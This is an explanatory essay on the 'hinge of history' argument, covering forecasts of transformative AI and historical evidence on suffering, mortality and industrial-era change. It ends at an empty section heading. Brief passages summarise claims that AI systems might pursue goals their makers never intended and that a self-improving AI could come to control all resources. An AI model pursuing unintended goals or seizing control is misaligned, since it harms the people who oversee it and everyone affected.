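# Arguments for treating transformative technology as a historical turning point

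## What the turning-point argument claims and where it comes from

Proponents of the turning-point argument hold that industrial technology changed the human condition within about two centuries, and that a further technology, usually advanced artificial intelligence (AI), could change it as much again. They conclude that anyone who cares about humanity's far future should attend to that second transition before most other things. The argument developed in moral philosophy and in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It is often called the "hinge of history", a phrase from the philosopher Derek Parfit, or the "most important century", a phrase from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

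### The argument in steps

Different authors supply different steps. Put together, they run like this:

1. Most people who lived before the industrial era suffered greatly, from hunger, disease and violence among other things.
2. Industrial technology then changed living conditions on a scale that nothing else in recorded history had matched.
3. Another technology could change them by as much again, for better or for worse.
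4. The way that change goes could shape the world for a very long time, perhaps permanently.
5. People alive now can affect how it goes, and far more than people at other times could.
6. So anyone who wants the long-run future to go well should put this transition at the centre of their thinking.

The first step is weaker than it may sound, because past lives could have held great suffering and still held enough happiness to outweigh it. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, discussed pessimists who think it wrong to inflict life's suffering on others by having children. He called their view "fairly plausible" for earlier centuries, but added that later generations would be able to prevent most human suffering. Earlier, in *On What Matters*, Parfit (2011) had leaned towards thinking that happiness exceeded suffering over the past as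 a whole. Steps 2 to 5 don't depend on whether it did. The balance of happiness and suffering matters more to the question of what people should want from the transition. In *Would extinction be so bad?*, the philosopher Roger Crisp (2021) calls the value of the planet's continued existence an open question, given the amount of suffering on it. Someone who shares his doubt can accept every factual step and still not count survival as a success.

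Step 6 also depends on a view about value. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present actions can make their lives better or worse. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill describes the worldviews behind the turning-point idea as longtermist and impartial. People who hold them judge events without favouring any particular person's standpoint, and they expect nearly all value to lie in the very far future because civilisation might last for billions of years and settle other star systems.

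Because nobody knows how that future will go, these authors compare actions by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. In a small example from MacAskill, a donor's best option today would produce 1 unit of good, and a later person's best option might produce either 2 units or 0.5. If the two amounts are equally likely, passing the money on has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the donor should wait. If the chance of 2 units is only 10 percent, the expected value is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the donor should spend now.

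The same arithmetic explains why longtermists care about events that may never happen, because even a modest probability multiplied by a future of billions of years gives a very large number. But anyone can abuse it by multiplying a minuscule probability by an enormous prize and demanding action on the result, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that he had argued against spending money on the basis of such reasoning. He based his own case on a probability of at least 10 percent that AI would bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within twenty years, and he thought 10 percent was large enough to distinguish from 5 percent.

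Step 4 relies on lasting outcomes, which the literature describes using two terms, "existential risk" and "lock-in". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lock-in is a state in which some group's values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. The two overlap because a sufficiently bad lock-in would be a drastic and permanent loss. A good lock-in is also conceivable, which is partly why step 3 includes the phrase "for better or for worse".

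### Size, persistence and influence

These steps contain three claims. The claim about size (steps 2 and 3) is that a technology would change living conditions or economic growth far more than ordinary innovations do. The claim about persistence (step 4) is that how the change goes would shape the world for a very long time. The claim about influence (step 5) is that people alive now can affect the long-run future far more than people at other times can.

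Each can hold without the others. The Black Death was an enormous shock, but life expectancy soon returned to roughly its old level, as far as Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, could tell from the historical estimates. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 for typewriters, has lasted ever since and makes very little difference to anyone's life; Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, use it to illustrate lock-in of a harmless kind. And if astronomers found a large asteroid on course for Earth, the one generation able to deflect it would have extraordinary influence over the long-run future without any technology having changed how people live. (Something lasts in that case too, namely human survival, but it is not the effect of an invention.)

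A large and lasting change that nobody can steer is an awkward case for the turning-point argument. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential. He makes a similar point about extinction. If the risk were high and people could do nothing to reduce it, that fact would interest historians but would not bear on what anyone ought to do.

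MacAskill's own measure, influentialness, is the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time. It depends on knowledge and access as well as opportunity. Because access differs between people, he suggests measuring influentialness for a particular person at a particular time. A rural farmer in the Central African Republic, for example, may live in a decisive century but have no means of affecting it. MacAskill chose the measure because it bears on whether altruists should spend their resources now or invest them for later use. That decision requires the comparison between present and future people in step 5. Someone who has already decided to spend this year, and is only choosing what to fund, can mostly ignore that comparison and ask whether the transition is a better use of money than the alternatives.

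### From Sagan to Karnofsky

In a 1994 passage that MacAskill quotes, the astronomer Carl Sagan extended the idea to other worlds, many of which may go through the same progression. Life evolves, intelligent beings emerge, and they discover science, which lets them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others perish.

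MacAskill believes that Sagan influenced Parfit, though this passage of Sagan's came ten years after Parfit first stated the idea. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that the part of moral theory that deals with future generations is the most important, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The phrase "hinge of history" comes from a remark in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that makes all three claims in a few lines. Parfit writes that the world has never changed as fast as in the last two centuries, and that people will soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors (size). If they act wisely in the next few centuries (influence), humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy (persistence). He concluded that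 avoiding an end to human history now matters most, which the abstract of *Are we living at the hinge of history?* also quotes.

Parfit went further in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, saying it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans can found a civilisation that spans the galaxy, lasts for billions of years and gives its members much better lives than most people have had, and humans could also prevent this from ever happening. In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) wrote that what later people achieve could not justify the suffering of the past, but might give everyone, including those who suffered most, reason to be glad that the universe exists.

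These passages give little support for step 5. MacAskill, who thinks the hinge claim is probably false, observes that Parfit's written work asserts it without arguing for it. The 2015 talk does contain one argument, that dangers such as a very large asteroid will become less critical once people live on several planets.

In 2017 Muehlhauser, a researcher for Open Philanthropy looking for good uses of money, asked which developments might have an extremely large impact on human civilisation, and whether anyone could nudge them in a good direction. He did not ask how long the effects would last. Much of his answer concerns the size of the industrial revolution, from which he concluded that possible developments may differ in importance by orders of magnitude. For example, he expected a universal cure for cancer, though a huge benefit, to have a vastly smaller impact than AI able to automate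 most human labour, or than preventing a large nuclear war.

Karnofsky put the pieces together in 2021 in a series of blog posts. His own summary, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, gives five points:

- The long-run future could be radically unfamiliar, anything from a utopia to a dystopia spread across the galaxy.
- It could arrive much sooner than most people think, if AI sets off an explosion in productivity.
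- AI of the relevant kind looks likely to arrive this century.
- The idea sounds too wild to take seriously, but there are good reasons to think that the times are wild.
- People living now could have a huge impact on huge numbers of later people, and they are not ready.

The posts take these up in a different order, as the roadmap to Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series* explains. Karnofsky begins with how wild our situation is. If humans or their descendants ever fill a galaxy that now looks empty, everyone alive today is among the first people there will ever be, whether the expansion starts in this century or in 100,000 years. He then asks what could bring it forward, and considers first the copying of human minds, then "digital people" (conscious people made of software), and then AI that automates scientific and technological research, which he named PASTA. A guest post explains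 why such systems might pursue aims that their makers never intended. Several posts on forecasting follow. In 2021 he gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The series closes with what to do. Karnofsky recommends actions that look good on almost any view and warns against rushing to do something.

Karnofsky uses "most important" in two senses, which he explains in the Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the first, this is the century in which humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events, and so their best chance to shape what comes after. In the second, whatever replaces them goes on to build stable civilisations with locked-in values across the galaxy for billions of years. If something like PASTA arrives this century, he gives the first at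 least a 50 percent chance and the second at least 25 percent. Combining these with his two-thirds forecast for transformative AI this century, and treating PASTA and transformative AI as the same thing, gives at least one in three and one in six. He offers these figures only as rough indications. He also thinks it is very unclear whether the result would be good or bad. In his summary, he says people today have the chance to matter this much if they can understand the situation well enough to find actions that help, which they may turn out to be unable to do.

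### What counts as transformative

A transformative technology is one whose effects would be comparable in size to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The yardstick comes from Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined transformative AI as AI that precipitates a transition at least comparable to one of those two. Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which an AI technology could pass in any of three ways:

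- It could perform every function of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It could drive the transition itself, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The turning-point argument doesn't require a machine that is conscious or matches people at everything. Open Philanthropy later stressed that it has a far larger change in mind than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

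Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found the comparison with the industrial revolution too vague. They distinguish three levels of transformative change, based on how broad the change is (how many areas of life it affects) and how extreme it is (how large it is for its time).

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
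| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to shift the measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank it below the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It altered daily life almost everywhere, but on its own it did not remake civilisation as farming had, or change the long-run trends in health and income as industrialisation did. Karnofsky's "transformative" therefore matches their top level, while a business writer who compares AI to electricity is describing their middle one. Even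 good evidence for that comparison would not show that AI will bring a change as large as those two revolutions.

All three of their levels also require "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo. This is a weaker condition than persistence in the turning-point argument, because a change can be impossible to undo and still lead to much the same outcome however people handle it. Nobody could now abolish electricity without great loss of life, but that doesn't mean how countries adopted it will matter in a thousand years.

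### Why most authors name AI

In 2016 Karnofsky also considered other candidates, including far better control over the human body and brain, extremely cheap clean energy, radically improved manufacturing, a social science good enough to redesign institutions, and catastrophes such as pandemics and worst-case climate change. With the main exception of pandemics, he did not think most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next twenty years. AI stood out to him because the field was moving fast, a few more breakthroughs might plausibly be enough, and nobody could name a clear obstacle. He also argued that strong progress in AI could speed up progress on almost everything else on the list, a reason that does not depend on the state of the field in any one year. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that no single technology has clearly produced a radical transformation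 by itself, and that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that yields a cluster of them.

These are mostly reasons to expect a large change. The argument linking AI to a lasting change comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Karnofsky credits as major influences. In MacAskill's summary of their view, an AI able to improve its own intelligence could become more intelligent than all of humanity combined, perhaps within days or weeks. Unlike a new energy source or manufacturing method, it would have goals of its own, and those goals, or those of whoever controlled it, would then determine how all the resources within reach are used.

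Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens matter to the argument for a different reason, which is that they might cause human extinction. MacAskill names both as the technologies behind the idea of a time of perils, and Crisp lists nuclear war and a synthesised pathogen alongside rapid climate change. Nuclear weapons are on the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels because they mainly changed war and international relations, but extinction would be the most persistent effect a technology could have. Whether nuclear weapons could cause it is disputed. In his 2015 talk, Parfit thought that nuclear war was probably not one of the ways human history might soon end.

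## What bones, records and ethnography show about suffering before industry

Step 1 of the argument is a claim about most past lives, but almost none of those people left any written trace, so researchers rely on three kinds of evidence. Ethnography comes from anthropologists who lived among twentieth-century hunter-gatherers and recorded their births, deaths and working hours. A few states and churches counted their people. Archaeologists dig up skeletons. Each kind has its own faults, so a finding that appears in all three deserves more trust. The best example is how many children died.

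### How many children died

Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, collected 20 mortality rates from hunter-gatherer societies and 43 from historical ones. On average, about 27 percent of infants died in their first year and about 47.5 percent of children died before puberty. The averages for hunter-gatherers alone were similar, at 26.8 and 48.8 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019). Worldwide, about 4 percent of children now die before 15, and national rates range from about 0.3 percent in several countries to 15 percent in Niger. The global death rate for children under five was 37.4 per 1,000 live births in 2024, according to WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026).

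Very different sources give similar estimates of child mortality before industry. Sweden founded a statistical office in 1749, and its data for 1750 to 1780 imply that 40 percent of children died before 15. Skeletons from Iron Age Mallorca and from southern Peru about two thousand years ago suggest that about half did.

All but one of the forager studies describe modern groups, which Volk and Atkinson chose because modern food and medicine had hardly reached them. The exception is Indian Knoll, a burial site in Kentucky from around 2500 BCE, where an estimated 56 percent died before puberty. Volk and Atkinson think their averages are too low, because early deaths often went unrecorded and small bones decay faster. But Karnofsky got a lower figure, 35 percent before age 15, in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* He took a crude average of the rates in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*,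 a survey by the anthropologist Robert Kelly. A range of 35 to 56 percent therefore seems fair.

Population growth provides a rough check on estimates of early mortality. Our World in Data points out that the world's population grew by only about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, although couples had many children. If women averaged five births and the population stayed level, about three in five children never became parents. Some of them will have died at twenty or lived long and childless, so slow growth supports the view that many people died young but doesn't establish the rate.

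### Why a life expectancy near 30 does not mean death at 30

Life expectancy at birth is an average over everyone born, so many infant deaths pull it far below the age that adults reach. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan, 2007) examines this effect in groups with little or no access to modern medicine, using deaths that fieldworkers documented. In five hunter-gatherer societies, life expectancy at birth ranged from 21 to 37 years. On average, 57 percent of children reached 15, and those who did could expect to live about 38 more years, to about age 53. If we assume for simplicity that the other 43 percent died at an average age of two, life expectancy at birth is 0.57 × 53 + 0.43 × 2, or about 31 years, although 31 is not a typical age of death.

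The most common age at death for adults was about 72, but only 18 to 35 percent of adult deaths, depending on the group, came at that age or later. More than a third of the foragers who reached 15 died before 45. In early childhood, foragers' death rates were over 100 times those of the United States in 2002, and at age 50 they were still about five times as high.

Sweden in the 1750s, with a life expectancy of 34, had almost the same pattern. Earlier farming societies may have done worse. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), a blog post collecting such estimates, cites life expectancies of 20 to 25 years for Roman Egypt, based on census returns on papyrus, and 24 for medieval Japan and 28 for Neolithic Czechia, both based on skeletons.

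Skeletal estimates of life expectancy for prehistoric foragers are also very low, at around 20 years. Gurven and Kaplan don't believe these estimates, which imply that 45-year-olds died at more than seven times the rate of living foragers of the same age. The two groups cannot differ much genetically, so Gurven and Kaplan suspect a bias in the samples or in how researchers estimate older adults' age at death.

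### Disease, hunger, violence and bondage

Illness was the main cause of death. Where there are no doctors, anthropologists learn about causes of death mostly by asking the survivors. Gurven and Kaplan had such reports for 3,328 deaths, and illness accounted for over half in every group except the Ache of Paraguay before contact with outsiders. Homicide and infanticide were fairly common among the Ache in that period. The shares are approximate, since a malnourished child with an infection has no single cause of death. They also depend on when the anthropologist arrived, because new diseases killed about 40 percent of the Ache in less than a decade after contact. Skeletons are of limited help. *Beyond dirty teeth* lists infections, metabolic disorders, tumours and injuries among the things specialists can identify in human remains, but an illness that kills quickly leaves no mark on bone.

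Height is the usual evidence for hunger, because children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become shorter adults. Kelly's survey gives average male heights for seven forager societies, and six of them are under 5'3" (160 cm), compared with 5'9" for American men today. Archaeological finds suggest somewhat taller people. Karnofsky's *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* gives overlapping ranges of 160 to 168 cm for men before agriculture and 164 to 169 cm for later pre-industrial European men. But height is an imprecise measure of hunger, because it depends partly on genes and because a population that was always slightly underfed can have the same average height as one that ate well between famines.

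Estimates of violent death vary much more. Karnofsky's figures for three nomadic forager societies are 330 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year among the Murngin of Australia, 160 among the Tiwi, also of Australia, and 42 among the !Kung of southern Africa. The Murngin rate is nearly eight times the !Kung rate, which is itself not far above 35.4, his high estimate for the world today. His low estimate for today is 7.4. Even at the Murngin rate, violence would account for only roughly a tenth of deaths in a stable population with a life expectancy of 31, where about 3,200 of every 100,000 people die each year.

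Historians can use court records to estimate homicide rates directly in parts of Europe from about 1300 onward, and those rates fell steeply. Karnofsky warns that larger wars and massacres may have offset some or all of that decline. He found almost no usable evidence for the millennia between the first farmers and those records.

The evidence on slavery and serfdom (the binding of peasants to a lord's land) is weaker still. Karnofsky calls the estimates he found of how many people were enslaved at different times "very rough", and saw no clear rise or fall before the last few centuries. Most early farming states seem to have had slaves. Among foragers, he found slavery mentioned only in settled societies, chiefly on the north-west coast of North America. Even a good written source allows a wide range of estimates. Roughly a tenth of the people recorded in the Domesday Book, a survey of England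 from 1086, are listed as slaves, but historians disagree about whether it counted slaves individually and everyone else by household. If it did, slaves made up a much smaller share of the population. Far more people owed labour to a lord, and whether to include them in the total depends on the definition of unfree.

### What skeletons can and cannot reveal

Goodman and Armelagos (1989) explain how archaeologists can infer hardship from bones. The environment supplies both food and dangers. Culture protects people from some of the dangers and adds others. The dangers that remain disturb the body by interrupting growth or causing disease, and some of these disturbances leave lasting traces in the bones.

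Short stature is one such trace. Another is enamel hypoplasia, a line or pit in a tooth where the enamel stopped forming for a while in childhood. Since enamel doesn't regrow, an adult's teeth preserve a rough record of bad spells decades earlier. Archaeologists also look for lesions, such as porous patches in the skull or new bone on the surface of the old.

A cemetery with more skeletal lesions can come from a healthier population. The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues argued this in 1992 and named the problem the osteological paradox. For example, two villages might catch the same infection. In the first, hungry children die within a week, before lesions can form on their bones. In the second, better-fed children live with the infection for months, long enough for lesions to form, and many recover. An archaeologist who counts lesions would wrongly conclude that the second village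 was sicker.

*From Optimism to Opportunity*, a review by McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons why skeletons can mislead about past health. People differ in frailty in ways their remains don't show (hidden heterogeneity). Those who died at a given age were also probably frailer than people of the same age who lived on, and a cemetery holds only the dead of each age (selective mortality). A skeleton with no signs of disease might belong to someone who was never ill, who recovered easily, or who died quickly.

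The marks are still useful, because researchers can check whether people with a given mark died younger than their neighbours without it. Among Ancestral Puebloans in North America, people with enamel defects in their canine teeth died younger. In medieval London, people whose new bone growth was still active at death had died younger than their peers, while those with healed growths had lived longer, which suggests that a healed lesion can be a sign of toughness.

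*Biological mortality bias in diaphyseal growth of contemporary children* argues that the bias doesn't always cancel out when archaeologists compare past populations, though some hope it does. Small, mobile, fairly equal bands probably vary less in frailty than crowded, unequal towns, so the size of the bias may differ between them. This is a problem because archaeologists compare these groups to study how farming affected health.

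### Did farming make life worse?

Farming began to spread around 10,000 BCE, and since the 1980s researchers have used skeletons to argue that it harmed health. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, early studies linked the change to shorter adults and more bone disease, and later work has mostly agreed. The likely causes are a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and more infection in permanent settlements. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, found that stature fell. In some other regions height held steady or rose. The drop was especially large in South Asia, about 9 cm among men, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*, and *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* reports enamel defects from the period when farming emerged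 there. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found impaired growth followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Part of the fall in height in Europe may reflect a change in ancestry rather than worse health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's height from their genes alone. European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and predicted height dropped sharply when agriculture arrived. This result can't be applied to other continents without DNA from them, and it doesn't explain enamel defects.

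Death rates are weaker evidence against farming. Volk and Atkinson found that about the same share of children died in forager and historical societies. Adult life expectancy may have been lower among early farmers than among foragers, but the evidence for that comes from comparing ancient censuses and skeletons with modern fieldwork, and Gurven and Kaplan's objection to skeletal ages applies here too. The safest conclusion is that children in many places grew less well after the change to farming, but it is unclear whether more of them died.

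Karnofsky guesses that life got noticeably worse for the average person with the move to settled farming, and he relies more on how societies changed than on bones. Settled farming societies had formal rulers and often slaves, and he thinks their violent death rates may have been about double those of nomads. He found no clear immediate benefit. He calls the time that followed the "mystery period". Child mortality and European heights appear flat as far back as the data go, and although incomes rose somewhat at first, it is hard to tell whether people were better off or merely richer. He suspects that most of any improvement before industry happened after 1300.

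Karnofsky's chart of average quality of life dips when farming begins, but he based that dip on judgement. He explains in *Has Life Gotten Better?* that the chart mostly follows income per head. For the period before farming, he assumed that 75 percent of people were nomadic and egalitarian, and treated that way of life as worth a fourfold increase in income. He calls this "somewhat arbitrary" and says that better data could easily change his mind about the whole period.

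### How good was the forager's life?

The historian Darrin McMahon also thinks that farming made most people less happy, and describes life before it more favorably. McMahon writes in *From the Paleolithic to the Present* (2018) that early foragers ate well, escaped epidemics, could walk away from bullies, and lived past sixty if they survived infancy. The last claim is too generous if Gurven and Kaplan's groups are representative, since even those who had reached 15 died at 53 on average. McMahon adds that this was not a golden age, and mentions mass graves with shattered skulls.

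Much of the favorable view of forager life goes back to the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who called foragers the "original affluent society" because they wanted little and seemed to work little. One of the best-known figures was a working week of 12 to 19 hours among the Ju/'hoansi (or !Kung). In a survey that Karnofsky quotes at length, Kelly explains that critics found this figure counted only time spent in the bush finding food. With cooking, toolmaking, fetching water and firewood, and looking after children, the Ju/'hoansi worked well over 40 hours. Kristen Hawkes and James O'Connell found a working week of nearly 70 hours among the Ache. One of Sahlins's Australian datasets came from a few days' experiment with nine adults who had no dependents.

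These corrections refute the claim of a 12-hour week, but they don't show that foragers worked harder than people do now. Most modern figures for the working week also leave out housework and childcare, so a fair comparison would have to include them for both groups. Karnofsky answers that free time would not make up for so much early death.

Another objection is that there was no single "forager's life." In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that early societies took many political forms. Some moved between hierarchy and equality with the seasons, and some large early settlements have left little sign of rulers. If they are right, farming did not push everyone from one kind of society into another. Karnofsky allows for some of this. He estimates that 50 to 100 percent of people in the distant past lived in nomadic,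 equal societies, and says that if settled and unequal foragers were common, the distant past was worse than he thinks and the apparent decline with farming was smaller.

This dispute about foragers matters less to step 1 than its prominence suggests, because there were so few of them. By either of the two counts below, fewer than a tenth of the people born before industry were born before farming began. The rest lived in a world with farming, and nobody describes the average peasant's life as favorably as some describe the forager's.

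### Counting the dead children

Most writers put the number of people who have ever lived at 117 billion, a figure from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which places 97.6 billion of those births before 1750. The bureau's demographers multiplied rough estimates of population by assumed birth rates. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts only 50,000 years ago and gives about 93 billion. The later start explains some of the difference, since Kaneda and Haub (2021), in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, attribute around 8 billion births to the time before 50,000 years ago.

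Random Lives arrives at 66 billion, of which about 47.5 billion fall before 1800. Most of the disagreement comes from a single assumption. When a population is neither growing nor shrinking, its birth rate equals one divided by its life expectancy, so shorter lives imply more births. The bureau assumed that people lived only 10 to 12 years on average for most of human history and set the birth rate at 80 per 1,000. Random Lives assumed 24 years for farming populations, which gives 42 per 1,000, and could find no scholarly source for any stable population with lives as short as the bureau's. (It has a weak spot of its own, as its author admits: a language model mostly guessed the populations before 10,000 BCE. But that period adds only about 3 billion births.)

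Multiplying each count by the range of child mortality gives the number of children who died before industry, in billions:

| Share dying before about 15 | Random Lives (47.5 billion births before 1800) | Population Reference Bureau (97.6 billion births before 1750) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent (average from Kelly's survey) | 17 | 34 |
| 47.5 percent (Volk and Atkinson) | 23 | 46 |
| 56 percent (Indian Knoll) | 27 | 55 |

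Our World in Data does a similar calculation with 102 billion births before 1850 and a child mortality rate of 50 percent, and gets a little over 50 billion deaths. But those two inputs are inconsistent. If half of all children reached 15 and life expectancy was 12, the survivors would have had to die at about 22 on average. A life expectancy that low suggests that far more than half of children died. The lower column therefore looks more believable, but it is uncertain too. Random Lives gives ranges that add up to between 36 and 64 billion births before 1800, so the evidence permits little more precision than "tens of billions".

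### How people felt

None of this measures suffering directly. McMahon notes that historians can't survey the dead and must rely on proxies, as the Marquis de Chastellux did in 1772 when he tried to infer "public felicity" from levels of slavery, war and famine. Surviving writings are hard to generalise from. McMahon quotes a speech in Herodotus which says that nobody is so happy that he does not wish, more than once, to be dead. A Greek historian wrote that speech for a Persian nobleman, so it is poor evidence about Persian farmers. When Karnofsky compared foragers with people in rich countries today, he entered "unknown" for self-assessed well-being, friendship, job satisfaction and meaning.

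A hard life can still be worth living. People who expect to bury children, and who know nobody whose life is different, may still enjoy most of their days. Some psychologists argue that humans evolved to have pleasures that fade quickly and fears that keep them alert, which would make any gap in happiness between easy and hard lives smaller than the gap in conditions. Researchers cannot test this hypothesis on people who lived in the eleventh century.

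The answer also depends on whether one counts lives or time lived. In the life expectancy example above, 43 percent of people died as children, but their lives made up only about 3 percent of all years lived. Someone who counts lives will give those short ones great weight, and may doubt that a few months ending in fever were good for the infant. Someone who counts time lived will look mainly at adults, but child deaths still matter because of the grief they caused. In one Bavarian village after 1750, married women had 5.6 children on average and saw 2.8 of them die before age 15. Most people before industry very likely either died as children or lost children of their own, but the evidence doesn't settle whether their lives contained more bad than good.

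### Wild animals

All these numbers leave out animals. Karnofsky, who mentions factory farming as a massive recent change for the worse, left them out of his charts because including them makes the overall trend too hard to judge. Others think wild animals account for most of the suffering. *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, and *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, by the writer Brian Tomasik, start from the fact that many species have far more young than can survive. If a fish lays a million eggs in her life and the population stays level, about two of her offspring live to breed. The others starve, get eaten or fall ill, most of them very early. On this view, nature has contained more misery than happiness for hundreds of millions of years, and far more misery than humans have experienced in all their history.

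The argument assumes that the young animals can feel, which is doubtful for eggs and larvae and disputed for insects. It also assumes that a painful death outweighs whatever good the short life contained, and that tiny amounts of suffering can be added up across enormous numbers of creatures. Ng also offered a mathematical model in which evolution tends to produce more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in it, and the corrected model leaves open which of the two is greater. The observation about surplus young still stands, but how bad it makes the past depends almost entirely on which animals are conscious and how much they feel.

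## What changed with industrialisation, and how much of it technology caused

Step 2 of the argument claims that living conditions changed more after industrialisation than at any earlier time on record, and that industrial technology caused the change. The evidence for the first claim is good, though less precise than the usual charts make it look. The second claim is harder to establish, partly because British engineers built the famous machines several generations before most people's lives got much better.

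### Muehlhauser's six measures

In his 2017 report, Muehlhauser tried to measure how much bigger the industrial change was than anything before it. He listed what he thought mattered most for human well-being, looked for figures going back to 1000 BCE, and ended up with six measures that run to the year 2000.

| Measure | Main source | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Historians' regional estimates | 25 to 30 years | About 66 years by 2000 |
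| GDP per person, in 1990 dollars | The economist Brad DeLong | 90 to 200 dollars | 6,539 dollars by 2000 |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economists' estimates from 1820 on | Nearly everyone | Long fall |
| Energy captured per person | The historian Ian Morris | Very slow rise | Steep rise |
| War-making capacity | Ian Morris | Tiny by modern standards | Steep rise |
| Share of people living in a democracy | The Polity IV dataset | Under 1 percent | Steep rise |

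GDP (gross domestic product) per person is the value of what an economy produces in a year, divided by its population. Energy capture covers food, fuel and raw materials. Muehlhauser uses war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology in general, because he reasons that a society able to fly bombs around the world can also fly people and medicine.

All six measures turn sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy may have moved by about 5 years in the whole period before industrialisation, and it then rose by about 36. For income, ratios are a better guide than an ordinary chart, where any steady percentage growth looks flat at first and steep later. DeLong's highest income figure for the time before 1800 is a little over twice his lowest, whereas income doubled about five times between 1800 and 2000. When Muehlhauser added other major historical events to his chart, none coincided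 with a similar change. He thinks the only serious rival is the start of farming, which came before written records.

The early part of the picture is flat partly because of how he drew it. He had no continuous data on life expectancy before the modern era, so he drew a slowly rising line through the range that historians seem to accept, which cannot show swings. The regional estimates in his notes vary more, from 22 years for monks in fifteenth-century Canterbury to around 40 in one account of late imperial China. He drew a similar line for extreme poverty before 1820. The Polity IV data on democracy start in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. These shortcuts probably don't change the result. Even if average life expectancy had moved by 15 years before industry, the later rise would be more than twice as large.

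Other limits matter more. Morris estimated energy and war-making only for the leading region in the West and the one in the East at each date, so the average person's energy use probably rose less steeply. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run figures for happiness or social life. People who now live in conditions like those of the past tend to report low well-being, but people also adapt to their circumstances, so he thinks it is hard to say what a chart of happiness would look like. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the change, and called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong".

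Since 2000 most of the trends have continued. The United Nations put global life expectancy at about 73 years in 2024. In *Global extreme poverty*, a study of the period since 1820, Moatsos defines poverty by the cost of basic goods and estimates that extreme poverty had fallen to 10 percent of the world's population by 2018. Democracy, however, has declined. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated that 72 percent of people lived under autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978.

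Karnofsky tried to fill some of the gaps by searching every chart on Our World in Data for those relevant to quality of life. He found consistent improvement in poverty, hunger, physical health and education. Available measures of mental health look mostly flat, while obesity has risen since 1975 and deaths from drug use have risen since 1990. Life satisfaction in Europe has risen, but those surveys only began in 1973. He found no good long-run data on job satisfaction or on whether people find their lives meaningful, though he guesses that job satisfaction improved because people have more choice. Most of his series begin in the nineteenth or twentieth century, so they are good evidence that life was better in 2000 than in 1900 but little evidence of how the first factories affected people's lives.

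### The gap between the machines and the gains

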